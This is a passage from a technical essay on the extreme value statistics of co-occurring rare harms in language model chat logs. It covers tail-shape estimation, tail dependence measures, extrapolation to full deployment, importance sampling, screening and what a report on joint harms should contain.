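The best evidence on how these problems affect language model data comes from a study of one score at a time. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) asked whether two models with the same average toxicity could differ in the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly answers become rarer as toxicity rises. The parameter ξ of the generalised Pareto distribution describes this shape, and it is the same parameter that gives eta when a team fits the distribution to T. The tail falls off exponentially if ξ is 0 and is heavier if ξ is positive. If ξ is negative, scores have a maximum.

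Zhou gave four small open models (two with 3 billion parameters, one with 8 billion and one with 12 billion) 30,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, scored the completions from 0 to 1. Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any comparison of two models had to pass:

1. The average scores are practically equal, with the whole 95% interval for the difference inside a tolerance.
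2. The same holds for the average of the worst tenth.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. The generalised Pareto distribution fits those scores.
5. The estimated shape changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves slightly.

A pair that passed all five counted as different in shape only if the 95% intervals for ξ didn't overlap and the estimates were more than 0.10 apart.

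#### Three false alarms

A pilot with 2,000 prompts compared one of the 3-billion models with a copy of itself that had random noise added to its input. The estimated shape parameter was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28. The fit looked good in both cases. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold for each version. The formula for the generalised Pareto fit gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the pilot's difference, so 0.28 was consistent with sampling error.

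Saturated scores can also make tails look heavier than they are. With 30,000 prompts, all four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with shapes between 0.9 and 1.2 for the worst 5% of scores, but the distribution fitted badly for three of them. Detoxify's scores cluster just below 1. For the 12-billion model, 14% of the scores in the worst 1% were above 0.9, and the estimated shape there was −1.01, which describes a hard maximum. Zhou then converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the top of the scale. At the worst 1%, the distribution now fitted all four models, with shapes between −0.18 and 0, which indicate light tails.

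One apparent difference between models came from the choice of threshold. Zhou compared the six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the worst 5% to the worst 1%. At the worst 3%, one pair passed the first four checks, and the two models' estimates differed by 0.139 with intervals that didn't overlap. No pair passed at the other four thresholds. The difference depended on a single estimate of 0.008 for one model, whose estimates had a standard deviation of 0.17 across thresholds, and the stability check rejected the result.

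#### How much weight the study can bear

No pair met all the criteria, and Zhou concluded that tail shape adds no information beyond the averages in this setup. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, as Zhou partly acknowledges. Only one pair was close enough in both averages to be compared, and its shapes differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10. In simulations, the criteria detected a true difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time, and the detection rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 0.15. The final comparison also used the worst 1% of scores, or 300 per model, which is below the study's minimum of 500. With 300 scores, the standard error of a single shape estimate is about 0.06, so the stability check can easily reject a shape that is in fact constant.

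The false alarms are more convincing than the final conclusion because Zhou could identify why each one disappeared. They came from test prompts and older, small models, but they could also occur with larger models.

#### What applies to pairs of harms

For pairs of harm categories, the sample-size check should count joint extremes. Under Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 between shape parameters (ξ) near 0 requires 1,570 scores per model. The requirement grows with (1 + ξ)², so comparing two values of η near 0.8 requires about 5,100 joint extremes in each log. If an extreme is a score in the worst 1 in 1,000 for its category, the normal copula used above implies that each log needs about 54 million conversations.

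The checks on fit and stability apply directly to T. In a second experiment, Zhou scored the same completions by how improbable they were under another model, and the distribution did not fit at any threshold tested. The highest-scoring completions were stray code and boilerplate. The highest harm scores can also come from a mixture, for example of real crises and fiction.

The averages don't have to match, because ranks remove the marginal distributions. The logarithmic conversion isn't needed either, because it leaves every rank unchanged, so it also can't repair the order of saturated scores. Detoxify scored a fictional death threat, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument within 0.003 of each other, all above 0.995. Near-ties like these cause the same problem for joint extremes as the exact ties described earlier.

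### Conversations that are not independent

All the sample sizes so far assume that conversations are independent. In a real log, the same user may discuss the same crisis every evening, and merging each incident's conversations into one row, as recommended earlier, won't remove all such dependence.

If the 30 self-harm exceedances in the small log came from ten users with three nearly identical conversations each, the team would effectively have ten observations, and the upper limit on chi(u) after finding no joint extremes would be 26% instead of 9.5%. If 464 joint extremes came in groups of five near-copies, they would carry about as much information as 93 independent ones, and the true standard error of eta would be more than twice what the formula gives.

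One remedy is to thin the data. Draisma and colleagues kept only the maximum of each sea variable per storm, and Hui and colleagues used share prices from every other day. A company can instead keep the whole log and compute intervals by resampling users. It draws as many users as the log contains, at random and with replacement, and includes all of a user's conversations each time it draws that user. It then ranks the conversations again and recalculates chi(u) and eta. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each measure gives an interval that allows for repeated conversations by the same person.

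This bootstrap has two weaknesses that matter for rare harms. If the log has no joint extremes, neither does any resample, and the interval for chi(u) runs from 0 to 0. The team should then use the upper limit from the start of this section, with the number of users in place of the number of exceedances. If most joint extremes come from one user, the results split into two groups, because about 37% of the resamples leave that user out. The interval is then very wide, as it should be when most of the evidence comes from one user.

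Resampling users also doesn't account for a cause that affects many users at once, such as a faulty update. Resampling whole days would, but a three-month log has only about 90 days to draw from.

### Many pairs at once

Ten harm categories form 45 pairs. If a team tests each pair at the 5% level and every null hypothesis is true, it should expect two or three false rejections. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false rejection would be 90%.

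The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. It works however the tests depend on each other, but it needs more data. With 45 pairs, the level drops to about 0.11%, and telling an eta of 0.8 from 1 takes about 1,120 joint extremes instead of 464, and almost 12 million conversations instead of 4.9 million. In the log of 30,000 conversations, the upper limit for a pair without joint extremes rises from 9.5% to 20% if it must hold for all 45 pairs at once.

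Whether to correct for multiple testing depends on how the team will use the results. If it wants to announce that none of its harms are asymptotically dependent, it should correct, because each false rejection would give people false reassurance. If it only wants to choose which conversations to read, a correction would save a few hours of reading but hide real problems.

Hui and colleagues classified all 2,145 pairs among their 66 stocks. They used a Bonferroni level of 2.5% for each test, which appears to correct for the two tests that a pair can go through but not for the number of pairs. They also repeated the bootstrap 50 times per pair and averaged the classifications. Averaging reduces the random variation from resampling, but all 50 repetitions use the same 822 observations, so they can all produce the same wrong classification.

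Some less wasteful methods combine the evidence from many tests into one. *Empirical tail dependence functions in high dimensions* (2026) does this for locations on a grid, to test whether tail dependence between neighbours is the same in every direction. The test approximately controls the error rate in finite samples. A company could use such a test to find out that its pairs of harms differ in tail dependence, but not which pair is the problem.

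Combining results also requires care because the tests share data. The test for self-harm and delusion uses the same 30 self-harm exceedances as the test for self-harm and emotional reliance. According to *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025), a popular family of methods for combining p-values usually assumes that the p-values are asymptotically independent, meaning that very small ones seldom occur together. Normally distributed test statistics meet this condition unless they are perfectly correlated. Counts of a few joint extremes are far from normal, so the company would have to check the assumption by simulation or use the Bonferroni correction.

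### Comparing two logs

Often the question is whether a new model has changed the way harms coincide. Engelke, Naveau and Zhou (2026), in *A Kullback–Leibler divergence test for multivariate extremes*, propose a test for two samples that could be used on logs from before and after a release. (This Zhou is Chen Zhou, a statistician in Rotterdam, not the Luca Zhou of the toxicity study.)

The team converts each log separately to the unit-Pareto scale and keeps its k most extreme conversations. It then divides these conversations into K groups and compares each group's share across logs. In this invented example, k is 200, K is 3, and a conversation is extreme if it is severe in at least one of two categories.

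| Group | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Severe only for self-harm | 90 | 80 |
| Severe only for delusion | 90 | 80 |
| Severe for both | 20 | 40 |

With p for the shares before the release and q for those after it, the divergence is

D = sum over the groups of (p − q)(ln p − ln q).

Here D is 0.081, and most of it comes from the last row. If the team knew the true margins, it could compare kD/2, which is 8.1, with a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The 5% critical value is 5.99, so this change would be significant. With ranks the distribution is more complicated, so the team instead splits one log into two random halves, computes D between them, divides it by two because the halves are smaller, and repeats this a thousand times. The results show how large D becomes when nothing has changed. In a chat log, the split should keep each user's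 conversations together.

The test can detect changes that chi misses. Engelke and colleagues simulated pairs of distributions with the same chi, one symmetric and one asymmetric. A division into three groups like the one above could not distinguish them, but dividing the extreme points by their angle (how much worse one variable is than the other) could. In that comparison, power kept rising up to eight groups. For two symmetric distributions that differed in the strength of their dependence, it levelled off at four or five. With too many groups, each contains only a few points and the shares become noisy.

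They also applied the test to the heaviest rainfall in Bordeaux, measured over six minutes and over an hour. Plots of chi(u) suggested no difference between the seasons, but with four groups, the test found differences between all pairs except spring and autumn.

The test's result also depends on the threshold. When two simulated distributions had the same limit but differed at moderate levels, the test rejected equality until the threshold was high. A company may still want to know about a change at the level of the worst 1 in 100, even if the limit is the same, so rejecting equality at a lower threshold isn't necessarily an error.

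An empty group is a more serious obstacle for rare harms, because the formula contains the logarithm of zero if one log has no joint extremes. The theory assumes that every group keeps a positive share in the limit, which fails for the joint group if the harms are asymptotically independent. In that case, a team can compare the two counts of joint extremes directly.

The test also uses only ranks by design, so it can't detect changes in the margins. If a new model made severe self-harm and severe delusion conversations ten times as common but left their copula unchanged, the test would show no difference. The company therefore also needs to count joint extremes at fixed severity levels, with the same judge scoring both logs.

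A release may have changed tail dependence even if a test finds no difference. Luca Zhou's first two checks account for this by requiring the whole interval for a difference to lie inside a tolerance. Suppose chi(u) is 0.10 both before and after a release, and the company wants to show that it changed by less than 0.02. For an 80% chance of success, the company needs about 4,700 exceedances per category in each log, or 4.7 million conversations per log if the threshold marks the worst 1 in 1,000. A new model would have to be in use for some time to produce that many conversations.

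## Extrapolating from a log to full deployment

A log usually covers only part of a model's use. Suppose a team has 1.5 million conversations, about as many as the Claude study sampled, and wants to predict what a billion will contain. The team sets the threshold for each of two harm categories at the worst 1 in 1,000 conversations, so each category has 1,500 exceedances. If 150 conversations exceed both thresholds, chi(u) is 0.1.

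If future use resembles the log, a billion conversations will contain about 100,000 joint extremes at this threshold, about 667 times as many as the log. But the team probably cares more about conversations that are among the worst 1 in a million for both harms. The log has only one or two exceedances per category at that level, so the team has to extrapolate from the joint rate at 1 in 1,000 to a threshold 1,000 times stricter.

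### Constant chi or eta

The simplest rule assumes that chi(u) has reached its limit and stays there. Joint extremes then become rarer at the same pace as single ones:

joint rate at the new threshold = joint rate at the old threshold / r,

where r is how many times stricter the new threshold is. The second rule divides by r^(1/eta) instead. It follows from the Ledford-Tawn model described earlier, which Ledford and Tawn (1997), in *Modelling dependence within joint tail regions*, developed further. When eta is 1, the two rules are the same.

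The table gives the expected number of joint extremes in a billion conversations under each rule, starting from the 150 in the log.

| Rule | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chi | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| eta = 0.9 | 100,000 | 7,700 | 600 | 46 |
| eta = 0.8 | 100,000 | 5,600 | 320 | 18 |
| eta = 0.65 | 100,000 | 2,900 | 84 | 2.4 |
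| eta = 0.5 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

Estimates from the log don't narrow this down much. If the Hill estimate of eta is 0.8, its standard error with 150 joint extremes is about 0.065, and the 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.93. The forecast in the last column then ranges from 3 to 59. With the noisier generalised Pareto fit, the interval covers almost every row of the table.

Draisma and colleagues tested both rules on simulated data with known probabilities. From samples of 1,000 points, they forecast the probability of a joint event that occurs once in 100,000 cases. For a distribution with an eta of 1/2, the median forecast with constant chi was 12 to 84 times too high, depending on how many large observations they used. With an estimated eta, the median was between 33% and 76% of the true value. For an asymptotically dependent distribution, constant chi did better, with medians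 between 30% and 114% of the true value, compared with 13% to 167% for the estimated eta. Estimating eta is therefore somewhat less accurate when the harms are asymptotically dependent, but it avoids the very large errors when they aren't.

Forecasts for a fixed severity level, such as a score above 95, also require a model of each margin. In the same simulations, the median forecast for normally distributed data was practically zero, because the fitted margins often had an upper limit below that level. Thresholds based on ranks avoid this problem.

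### The conditional model

Both rules describe only the region where both harms are extreme. *A conditional approach for multivariate extreme values* (Heffernan and Tawn, 2004) models how large the other variables are when one is extreme. For extreme cases, its scale is close to the natural logarithm of the unit-Pareto value, so the worst 1 in 1,000 conversations begin at about 6.9 and the worst 1 in a million at about 13.8.

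If a conversation has a self-harm value of y, above some high threshold, and the two harms are positively dependent, its delusion value is

a × y + y^b × Z.

The parameter a describes how much delusion increases with self-harm, and b describes how the spread changes as self-harm gets worse. Z is a random residual whose distribution doesn't depend on y. If a is 1 and b is 0, the gap between the two values has the same distribution at every level of self-harm, and the harms are asymptotically dependent. If a is between 0 and 1, delusion typically gets worse as self-harm does, but by a smaller amount, so the gap widens and the harms are asymptotically independent.

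For a normal copula with a positive correlation, a is the square of the correlation in the limit, and b is 1/2. With a correlation of 0.6, a is 0.36. When Z is 0, a conversation at the 1-in-1,000 level for self-harm is at about the 1-in-12 level for delusion, and one at the 1-in-a-million level for self-harm is only at about the 1-in-145 level.

To fit the model, the team estimates a and b from the exceedances as if the residuals were normally distributed. It then drops that assumption and keeps the observed residuals. A forecast takes four steps:

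1. Draw a self-harm value above the new threshold.
2. Draw one of the stored residuals at random.
3. Calculate the delusion value from the equation.
4. Repeat many times and count how often delusion is above its threshold too.

For example, with the values of a and b above, a logged conversation at the 1-in-3,000 level for self-harm and the 1-in-400 level for delusion has a residual of about 1.1. Combining that residual with a self-harm value at the 1-in-a-million level gives a delusion value at about the 1-in-8,600 level.

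The conditional model works for any number of categories. Unlike the constant-chi and eta rules, it can estimate how often one harm is extreme while another is only high. In simulations of two asymptotically independent distributions, Heffernan and Tawn found that assuming constant chi put joint events at levels 23% to 32% too high on the logarithmic scale. An error of 23% is enough to confuse the worst 1 in 1,000 with the worst 1 in 5,000. The conditional model and the eta rule had median errors of about 2% or less, and the conditional model's estimates generally varied less.

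#### Where the conditional model goes wrong

The team has to fit the model twice, once for delusion given self-harm and once for self-harm given delusion, and the two fits can give inconsistent results for joint extremes. Heffernan and Tawn deal with this by using the model that conditions on the more extreme variable in each region.

The stored residuals also limit what a forecast can contain. *Model-based inference of conditional extreme value distributions with hydrological applications* (2018) points out that each residual produces only one curve of possible outcomes. This limit matters most when the log has few exceedances and many categories. The forecast will omit any combination of harms that requires a residual the log doesn't contain.

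According to *Extremal Characteristics of Conditional Models* (2022), a model with the correct limiting parameters can still have the wrong eta, and so give the wrong rate. For the normal copula with a correlation of 0.6, the limiting parameters imply an eta of 0.69, while the true value is 0.80. For a threshold 1,000 times stricter, the model would make joint extremes about 22,000 times rarer, while the true figure is about 5,600.

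A mixture of causes can also distort the estimates. Heffernan and Tawn simulated 5,000 points in which about a quarter of the extremes in one variable came with an extreme in the other, while the rest were unrelated to it. The true limit of a is 1, but the estimate was 0.11 because most of the extremes were unrelated. A log in which a shared cause accounts for a quarter of the severe delusions could give a similarly low estimate. The forecasts were only slightly affected, since a high estimate of b partly made up for the low a, but a rarer cause would appear in fewer data points.

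The eta rule and the conditional model both assume that a limiting form holds exactly above the chosen threshold, as *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) notes. Heffernan and Tawn's resampling intervals don't account for uncertainty about where that threshold should be.

#### Newer methods for both classes

Recent methods also avoid choosing between asymptotic dependence and independence in advance. Majumder and Murphy-Barltrop use the fact that a large cloud of points fills a fixed shape when its coordinates are put on a logarithmic scale and divided by the logarithm of the sample size. The shape reaches the corner where both variables are largest if they are asymptotically dependent, and usually stops short of it if they are asymptotically independent. Their Bayesian method estimates the shape and gives a range of plausible joint probabilities,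 but only for two variables.

*Clustering of multivariate tail dependence using conditional methods* (O'Toole, Rohrbeck and Richards, 2025) fits the conditional model at many sites and groups the sites with similar tail dependence. Because the method compares the fitted models, it works even if a site has no joint extremes, where an earlier clustering method fails. The paper applies it to rain and wind in Ireland. A company could treat each language or product as a site and combine the data within a group to get more precise estimates.

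### Forecasts for one harm at a time

Researchers have tested extrapolation on language models, but only for one harm at a time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how risky the worst query will be when a model receives many more queries than its developer tested. For each test query, they estimate the "elicitation probability", which is the probability that the model's reply shows a certain behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability can be above zero even for a query that the model almost always refuses.

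They then take the ten highest probabilities, convert each probability p to −log(−log p), and plot the results against the logarithm of the number of queries it takes to find one that risky. The points tend to lie near a straight line, so they extend the line to estimate the highest probability among a larger number of queries. For instance, if the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1 in 1,000, extending the line gives about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

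The main test covered 19 chemical and biological substances and four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a distribution to all the queries. In other tests, the forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude of query volume.

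Two such forecasts, one for self-harm and one for delusion, would not show how often the harms occur together, and neither do the separate rates in published log studies. The riskiest queries for one harm may be harmless for the other. A joint forecast would have to score every sampled reply for both harms and extrapolate the probability that a single reply contains both.

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. No single sentence can represent severe self-harm combined with severe delusion, so a company would have to sample many replies per query, which takes much more compute. For harms that develop over a long conversation, it would also need a realistic simulated user.

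#### Fewer samples for rare outputs

Importance sampling can reduce the number of replies needed to estimate the probability of a rare harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies it by changing a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more often. To correct for the change, the method weights each reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. If 10% of the altered model's replies are harmful, and these replies have an average weight of 0.001, the original model's probability of a harmful reply is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 replies, the altered model would produce about 50 harmful ones, while the original would probably produce none.

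In tests on small open models, these estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The tests also showed that ordinary evaluations easily miss rare failures. When Phi-4 answered each of 313 harmful requests once, 1% of the requests led to a harmful answer. With 10,000 attempts per request, 27% led to at least one. Rewording one request to Llama-3.1-8B also raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

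A joint version of the method would count a reply only if a judge rated it severe for both harms. The altered model would have to produce both harms together, and in the same ways as the original. If it combined them only in fiction, while the original sometimes did so with a real user in crisis, the estimate would usually be far too low, and nothing in the sample would reveal this. The judge would also have to be very accurate. If it wrongly found both harms in one of every 100,000 harmless replies, the method couldn't measure a true joint rate of one in a million.

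### One conversation in a million

All these methods extend a pattern in the available data, so they fail if a rare shared cause produces a different pattern. Suppose one conversation in a million is among the very worst for both harms because of something like a user's crisis or a compromised agent. At the 1-in-1,000 threshold, these conversations add 0.000001 / 0.001 = 0.001 to chi(u), which would raise it from 0.100 to 0.101 in the log described above.

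The log would contain an average of 1.5 of these conversations and 150 other joint extremes, and the number of other joint extremes varies by about 12 between samples. Finding one of these conversations would raise the Hill estimate of eta from 0.80 to about 0.84, an increase smaller than the estimate's standard error. The forecast for the worst 1 in a million would rise from 18 joint extremes to 28.

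But a billion conversations would contain 1,000 of these cases, enough to make up the entire worst millionth of both categories. Joint extremes would number ten times the constant-chi forecast, which is usually the more pessimistic one, and over 50 times the original eta forecast.

The table shows the same cause when the two harms are otherwise independent.

| Threshold | chi(u) without the cause | chi(u) with it | Joint extremes in 1.5 million, with it | Joint extremes in a billion, with it |
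|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 151.5 | 101,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 3 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 1,010 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1 | 1.5 | 1,000 |

With the cause, chi(u) falls at first, as it would for independent harms, and then rises to 1. Any rule that extends the first part of the curve therefore predicts a further fall where chi(u) actually rises. If the severities of the harms are unrelated within the affected conversations, chi(u) falls again beyond 1 in a million and chi is 0. The harms are then asymptotically independent, but the deployment still contains 1,000 joint catastrophes.

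#### Why a better estimator can't solve this

If a shared cause affects one conversation in a million, a log of 1.5 million conversations has a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of containing no affected conversation. Such a log looks exactly like one recorded when the cause doesn't exist. Any method that correctly reports "no shared cause" 95% of the time when none exists must therefore miss this cause at least 21% of the time (0.95 × 22%). If the cause affects one conversation in ten million, the log contains no case 86% of the time and the method misses the cause at least 82% of the time, even though a billion conversations would contain about 100 cases.

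When an affected conversation appears, someone may notice it by reading the joint extremes. If the harms are independent, the table's expected count at the 1 in 10,000 threshold is only 0.015 joint extremes, so even one should attract attention. The affected conversation would be harder to spot if the harms were already dependent, because with an eta of 0.8 the first log would have about eight ordinary joint extremes at that threshold.

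A single case also gives only an imprecise estimate of the rate. The 95% interval for the expected count runs from 0.025 to 5.6, or 17 to 3,700 cases per billion conversations. Extrapolation assumes that the causes stay the same, but the log can't include jailbreaks that people discover later.

### Looking beyond the log

A company can get more evidence about rare joint extremes by examining more conversations or by creating conditions that might cause them. Each approach has drawbacks, including missing some causes.

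#### Screening with known weights

If the company stores all its conversations, it can run a cheap classifier on every one and an expensive judge on only some. Suppose the judge costs one cent per conversation and the classifier a hundredth of a cent. Judging a billion conversations would cost $10 million. Screening them all with the classifier and judging two million would cost $120,000.

The company could use those two million judgments on the one million conversations that the classifier flags and a random million of the remaining 999 million. Each conversation in the random sample stands for 999, so the estimate is

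joint extremes among the flagged + 999 × joint extremes in the random sample.

If the judge finds 940 joint extremes among the flagged conversations and one in the random sample, the estimate is 1,939. Without the random sample, the company would report 940 and not know that its classifier might miss half the cases. The same weights apply when the company ranks conversations or sets thresholds, because without them flagged conversations would make up half the data.

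Large weights make the estimate unstable. Here, one conversation in the random sample doubled it. If the sample had contained no joint extremes, the classifier could still have missed up to about 3,000. The company can reduce this uncertainty by judging more of the conversations that nearly triggered the classifier. For example, if it judges one in ten of them, each joint extreme it finds adds only 10 to the estimate.

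The classifier should flag conversations that look severe for either harm, since those that look severe for only one may turn out to be severe for both. Screening every conversation means processing many private ones, including those of users with no connection to any harm.

#### Importance sampling and deliberate tests

Importance sampling measures how often a model responds badly to a given prompt, but not how often users send such prompts. To predict the number of joint extremes, the company has to multiply the two frequencies, and the log gives only a rough idea of how often users send a prompt that occurs once in a million conversations. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside researchers usually don't have for the largest models.

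Deliberate tests have a similar limitation. A team could simulate 200 crises, or give agents a hidden malicious instruction, and count how many runs become severe in several harm categories. If 60 of the 200 simulated crises become severe in this way, the joint rate given such a crisis is about 30%. If between one in ten million and one in 100,000 real conversations involve such a crisis, a billion conversations would contain between 30 and 3,000 joint extremes. Despite this wide range, the test shows that the cause can produce joint extremes even if the log contains no examples, and the company can start fixing the problem immediately. The tests mainly take staff time, and they cover only causes that someone has thought of.

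#### Pooling data across developers

Ten developers with 1.5 million conversations each would have 15 million in total. If a cause affected one conversation in a million at every developer, they would expect 15 cases between them, and the chance of finding none would be about one in three million. They could share counts of joint extremes instead of conversations, which would better protect users' privacy.

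The developers would have to agree on harm definitions, severity levels and a common judge, and some would hesitate to tell competitors about their failures. Pooling helps much less when only one of the ten developers has a faulty model, because the combined data then contain the same 1.5 expected cases as that developer's own log. Before combining estimates, the developers should also check that their products have similar tail dependence, perhaps with the clustering method of O'Toole and colleagues.

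### Assuming a copula instead

When data are scarce, a company can also choose a copula and simulate outcomes from it. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes this for multi-stage processes. It suggests borrowing the margins from similar systems with longer records, such as conventional warehouse robots, and updating them as data on AI failures arrive. A copula or a model of transitions between working and failed states then links the stages.

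His example is an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In the AI version, each stage usually performs better but has a small chance of failing in an unusual way, about 2% for forecasting and picking. A normal copula links the three stages. Switching every stage to AI lowers the probability of a total loss above 30 from 17% to 5%, but raises the average loss in the worst 5% of cases from 50 to 63.

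These numbers illustrate the method and are not estimates of AI risk, because Perrier chose the distributions and their dependence instead of fitting them to AI failures. In the model of transitions, by contrast, switching to AI raises the probability of a large loss, defined there as a total above 100, from 4% to 11%.

The choice of copula largely determines how often a simulation predicts that the worst failures will coincide. By Sibuya's result, a normal copula makes them asymptotically independent before anyone looks at the data. In the earlier example of one billion conversations, a normal copula with a correlation of 0.6 predicts 14 joint extremes at the 1-in-a-million level. A Student-t copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom has a chi of 0.31 and predicts more than 300. Perrier mentions the Student-t copula among several options, so a company could run the simulation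 with each and report the range. Such a simulation can help identify which assumptions matter, but it can't show that joint catastrophes are rare.

### What a report on joint harms should contain

Readers can judge a company's claims about joint harms only if they know the counts behind them and how the company obtained them. A useful report would include:

- **Joint counts by threshold.** For each threshold, the report gives the number of conversations, the exceedances in each category and the joint extremes for each pair, including zeros. It also gives the number of conversations that are severe in three or more categories. Counts at fixed severity levels belong next to those based on ranks.
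- **Intervals.** Every estimate of chi(u) and eta comes with an interval that allows for repeated conversations by the same user. If a count is zero, the report gives an upper limit.
- **The screening rule.** The report explains what the screen looked for, how many conversations it removed, how many of those the company checked and what weights it used. It also mentions safeguards that end conversations early.
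- **The scorer's error rates.** These include false alarms and missed cases near the severe threshold, separately for single and joint extremes. The report also states whether one call to the judge scored several harms.
- **The basis of any forecast.** The report names the extrapolation rule and the threshold where it starts, and gives the forecast under constant chi for comparison. It also states how common an unseen cause could be. With 1.5 million conversations and no cases, the 95% upper limit is about two per million, or 2,000 in a billion.
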